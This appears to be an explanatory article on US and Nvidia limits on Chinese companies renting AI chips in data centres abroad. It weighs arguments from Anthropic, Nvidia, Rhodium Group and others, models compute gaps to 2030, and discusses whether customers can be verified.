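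Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, warns that authoritarian governments could write the rules for AI and use the best models for repression. It wants the United States "not to make it easier for the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] to catch up". Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would also gain commercially from the limits.

Some supporters of strict controls believe the next few years matter more than later ones. AI companies already use AI to help build their next models, a process called recursive self-improvement. If that process soon gives the leading country a lasting advantage, a wide gap in computing power in 2027 matters a great deal, even if it narrows by 2030. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of 2 December, attributes this view to Anthropic and many others. Some of them also want American developers to slow down for safety,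 but according to the note, the United States could do so without losing ground to China only if Chinese developers slowed down too.

In April 2026, Chan told Congress that Chinese start-ups lacked computing power because of limited capital as well as US controls. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Microsoft had spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. By December, DeepSeek and Moonshot had more money than computing power to spend it on, according to Jing Yang of The Information, interviewed in *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (Leong, 2026). For these two companies at least, the supporters' diagnosis fits better now than it did in April.

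The best argument that such limits do little to slow Chinese AI is that a large American advantage in computing power has produced only a modest lead. Dan Wang wrote on 12 November, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, that the United States had roughly seven times as much computing capacity as China, while its leading developers were six to nine months ahead. Supporters of the limits can answer that the lead would have been longer if Chinese companies had not been able to rent chips.

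### The case for letting Chinese companies rent

Nvidia wants as much of the world as possible to run AI on American technology. According to Rhodium Group, Jensen Huang and his allies argue that tighter controls would speed up China's efforts to make its own chips, and that the United States would lose a chance to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology.

Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) made a detailed case for renting in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, a week before the rule took effect. When a Chinese developer uses chips outside China, they wrote, American companies earn the profits, and the United States can watch what the developer does and cut it off almost instantly. American start-ups also benefit from the models and research that Chinese developers publish. Patel and colleagues support some restrictions, but prefer the MATCH Act, which targets chipmaking,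 to limits on remote access.

Washington has a harder time monitoring renters and cutting them off when the servers are abroad. The Carnegie Endowment noted that it can collect intelligence less easily there than at home. The new rule lets Washington threaten foreign operators but not switch off their servers.

The evidence on whether access to American chips keeps China dependent on them is mixed. Chinese companies clearly wanted the chips. By January 2026 they had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, nearly three times Nvidia's reported stock, according to the Institute for Progress. But China then blocked domestic sales of the H200, as The Next Web reported in July, so Beijing was pursuing self-reliance even when Washington offered more access. Patel and colleagues claim only that renting makes China "even slightly" less motivated to use its own chips.

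### Does a 49% share limit anything?

People who want a limit on quantity object that a percentage cap can allow almost any amount. A cloud company with 100,000 B300s could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies and stay within Nvidia's cap. Those chips would equal about 167,000 H100s, some 220 times what a data centre can provide to Chinese companies without a US licence. The allowance also grows whenever the company finds more customers elsewhere.

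Chinese customers could even spread out across firms without giving up any chips. Suppose two firms have 10,000 GPUs each. One rents 9,000 to Chinese companies, and the other rents all of its GPUs to Americans. If Chinese customers renting 4,500 GPUs swap places with Americans renting the same number, each firm has a Chinese share of 45%, which meets the cap. Chinese companies still rent 9,000 GPUs in total.

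The US rule avoids this problem by counting computing power, but Garcia Herrero writes that its threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre, so it also affects services that have little to do with building advanced models. The rule also doesn't limit the national total, because Chinese companies can rent a little capacity in each of many unlinked data centres.

Technical thresholds have failed before. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, finds that US officials underestimated how far developers could get by combining large numbers of weaker chips. It also finds that officials relied too much on limiting the speed of the links between chips, a speed that manufacturers could understate or let buyers change after the sale. Splitting one training job across many small, distant data centres would be much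 less efficient, but a company with no alternative might try it.

### Costs for firms that broke no law

Another objection is that the limits punish people who followed the rules. Parekh wrote on 17 November that the Malaysian rental business was mostly "a system the US government chose". Companies built data centres and borrowed money on that basis. According to The Next Web, an operator that has done nothing wrong may also lose its place on Nvidia's list of approved buyers because of a shareholder it can't easily explain.

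American investors will bear some of the losses. Garcia Herrero reports that US private equity firms own four of Southeast Asia's ten largest data-centre owners and are considering selling all four. Buyers may now offer less for them.

Supporters reply that the same region is a centre of illegal trade. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on its export blacklist, according to Rhodium Group. Investors also had some warning, because the House had passed a bill on remote access in January. Owners that filled their data centres with Chinese AI companies after that took a known political risk.

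This reply does not address the loss to a Thai university, or to an Indonesian rental firm with only Indonesian customers, which also need licences. Quick licensing would remove most of that loss, and BIS could offer it without letting Chinese companies rent more chips.

The limits could badly hurt Malaysia and still slow Chinese AI, so someone can believe that they work and also think they are unfair.

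### What research shows about limits on computing power

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), the study closest to this question, concludes that US export controls are unlikely to slow the discovery of better methods in rival countries. It lists techniques that made AI models more efficient or capable, estimates how much computing power researchers used to develop each one, and calculates how many they could still have discovered under various caps on that power. Doubling a cap made relatively little difference to the number. Only caps at a tenth to a hundredth of the computing power developers used to train the leading models of 2025 looked low enough to slow progress.

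But discovering a method takes much less computing power than building a leading model with it. A Chinese team might test a new training technique on 500 GPUs and then need 20,000 to apply it at full scale. So although the study is good evidence that Chinese research will continue, it only weakly supports the view that Chinese models will arrive on time. Later techniques may also need larger experiments than the ones the study counted.

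*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* goes further and finds little current or historical evidence that a performance gap created by export controls would last long. But it appeared in January 2026, when Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad, and it lists offshore data centres among the things the controls did not prevent. Its conclusion may not hold for controls that also cover renting.

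Chinese developers may also change their priorities. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) suggests that restrictions may have increased the value of models that anyone can download, adapt and run locally. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise finds that shortages and government policy have pushed Chinese developers towards other kinds of progress. A company could fall behind on the hardest tests and still gain users with a cheap model that runs almost anywhere.

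Estimates of how far China is behind don't yet show any effect from the limits:

| Source | Date | How far Chinese models are behind |
|---|---|---|
| Chan | April 2026 | Several months or more |
| Yusuf Mahmood, quoted by AEI | 2026 | About seven months |
| Wang, in Freedom Frequency | 12 November 2026 | Six to nine months |
| Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* | 27 November 2026 | Could reach nine months |
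| Parekh | 29 November 2026 | Growing from three to six months to nine |

Wang's range already reached nine months a week before the US rule took effect, so a nine-month gap measured in 2027 would not by itself show that anything had changed.

In the same weeks, the United States limited rentals and acted against smuggling, and American AI companies tried to stop Chinese developers from training models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. Parekh writes that they moved to block "all three at once". Ahmed also attributes a growing gap partly to the immaturity of Chinese chips and their software.

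Comparing Chinese companies could separate these causes. A crackdown on distillation affects any developer that learns from American models, while rental limits mainly hurt those that train abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained models abroad, whereas Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 on Chinese chips. If the companies that trained abroad slow down much more than Meituan, the loss of rented capacity is the more likely cause.

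### How fast can China make its own chips?

Much of the disagreement between Nvidia and the supporters of tighter limits comes down to Chinese chip production. Rhodium Group modelled how much more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies under two policies. In the lenient one, Chinese companies rent through large American cloud companies. In the strict one, the United States enforces limits on renting, stops smuggling and withdraws permission to sell the H200. The results for 2030 are:

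| US policy | Chinese chip output grows slowly | Chinese chip output grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5 times as much | 3 times as much |
| Strict | 17 times as much | 5 times as much |

For a given level of Chinese output, the strict policy always leaves a wider gap between American and Chinese computing power. But Nvidia argues that strict limits make Chinese output grow faster. If that is entirely right, the fair comparison is between a lenient policy with slow growth and a strict policy with fast growth. The United States has five times as much computing power as China in both cases, so the strict limits would not have widened the gap by 2030.

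The limits would still have made a difference earlier. In 2027 the gap is 12 times under the strict policy and 7 times under the lenient one. Someone who expects recursive self-improvement to decide the race within a couple of years could therefore accept all of Nvidia's predictions about Chinese chips and still want the limits.

Limits on renting would produce only part of the strict policy's effect. The Institute for Progress projects that rented chips will make up about 32% of Chinese computing power in 2027. If Chinese companies lost all of them and replaced none, a sixfold gap would grow to about 8.8-fold (6 ÷ 0.68). The rest of the increase to twelvefold would have to come from stopping smuggling and H200 sales.

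The slow-growth cases look more likely for the next year or two, because Chinese chipmakers are short of factory capacity and memory, and more orders can't fix that quickly. Predictions for 2030 deserve less confidence. CSIS recounts that US controls were meant to hold Chinese factories at 14 or 16 nanometres (a smaller number means a more advanced process), but in September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China. Making one phone processor is far from mass-producing AI chips, but it surprised people who had expected the controls to prevent it.

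### Training models or serving users

Limits on rented chips slow Chinese AI development most if companies use those chips for training. Garcia Herrero thinks China will mainly lose training capacity. That view is consistent with the industry's habit of training models abroad and running them at home, and with Tencent's warning that its next model may take longer.

If companies mostly used the chips to serve customers in other countries, the limits would first reduce their revenue. Any harm to their models would come later, because the companies would have less money to spend on the next ones.

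AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may reverse their current division of work by moving training to China and running their models abroad. The US rule encourages this because sites below its threshold can serve users but are too small for a large training run. Training in China would be slower, though, and would compete with other work for scarce Chinese chips.

Chinese developers don't always need to rent chips to reach foreign users. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American data centres and cloud services already help Chinese models spread. Limits on renting could therefore delay the next Chinese model without much reducing the use of existing ones.

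Companies now have little reason to publish where they trained their recent models, but releases over the next year may offer a clue. If new models come out later while foreign use of Chinese models keeps growing, the rented chips were probably more important for training than for running models.

### Who gets the chips that Chinese companies can't rent?

While chips are scarce, supplying one customer leaves fewer for others. The Institute for Progress calculated that, in place of each H200 it exports, Nvidia could have made B200s with 1.7 times as much processing performance. The tradeoff is simpler for a B300 meant for a Chinese renter, because another customer can use the same chip.

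The gap in computing power between the two countries would grow mostly because China loses these chips, whether or not Americans take them. Suppose again that the United States has six times as much computing power as China and that Chinese companies lose the 32% of China's total that they rent. The ratio rises to 6 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 8.8 if those chips sit idle, and to 6.32 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 9.3 if American developers use them all.

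The effect on who bears the financial cost is much larger. Nvidia can redirect an unsold B300 to a buyer in Texas, but a rental firm in Johor that already owns its servers has to find another customer for them. Such firms were still looking in late November.

If cloud operators fill their servers within a few months at close to US prices, most of the harm to lawful firms will have been temporary. A glut of chips in 2027 would make that much less likely and strengthen Nvidia's argument that the limits cost American companies money.

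### Can anyone check who the customer is?

Every limit on Chinese customers depends on identifying them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls assume somebody can check who uses a chip after its sale, detect shipments through third countries and stop banned customers from using the cloud, but the controls themselves provide none of these abilities.

A rental firm can ask for company documents to find out who owns its customer. If the Remote Access Security Act becomes law, cloud companies will have to check customers more thoroughly and keep records of individual transactions, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Wise, 2026). These checks would catch a subsidiary that openly belongs to ByteDance, but would work less well against a Singapore company with a local director and a hidden Chinese backer.

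The Institute for Security and Technology considers checks inside China especially difficult because buyers can move chips after import and use shell companies to hide who benefits. Checking rentals elsewhere should be easier, because an inspector can visit a data centre in Malaysia and count the servers. But the inspector still has to rely on the operator's records to learn who uses them over the internet.

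The largest rentals are also the hardest to hide. At the late-November price of $7.19 per GPU-hour, 2,000 B300s cost about $126 million a year. A small company with no products and no known investors would attract attention if it paid that much. A customer renting 50 GPUs is easier to miss, but can't train a leading model with them. The checks may therefore work well enough against large training runs, even if many small customers evade them.

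A reseller with a real business, such as Megaspeed, is a harder case. If a reseller has hundreds of customers in ten countries, a few Chinese ones can hide among them. Yang also discussed a $7.5 billion gap in the accounting for chips, which Leong describes as a sign of other intermediaries.

Stricter checks on rentals could push some companies towards smuggled chips, which are even harder to monitor. Nanos and colleagues have long counted significantly more GPUs exported from the countries that make them than are reported installed in data centres outside China. They believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source of the chips that reach China. If smuggling replaced much of the lost rental capacity, the limits would slow Chinese AI less, and the United States would lose the chance to see how the chips were used.

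### What would change the argument?

Garcia Herrero suggests watching Malaysia's server imports, cancelled leases, US licences for Chinese tenants, and whether American cloud companies take over empty space. These would show the effect on Southeast Asia fairly soon. The effect on Chinese models will show up later, because developers trained the models they are releasing now on capacity they already had.

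| View | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter limits slow Chinese AI | Companies that trained abroad fall further behind than those that trained on Chinese chips | Both groups keep up with American models through 2027 |
| Limits mainly help Chinese chipmakers | Chinese output grows much faster than forecasters expected before the rule, and foreign customers start buying | Output stays limited by factories and memory despite the extra demand |
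| Only a limit on quantity works | Under a percentage cap, Chinese customers move between firms and rent as much as before | Total Chinese rentals fall under a percentage cap alone |
| Lawful firms bear most of the cost | Firms without Chinese customers wait many months for licences, and data centres stay empty | BIS licenses these firms quickly, and other tenants fill the space |
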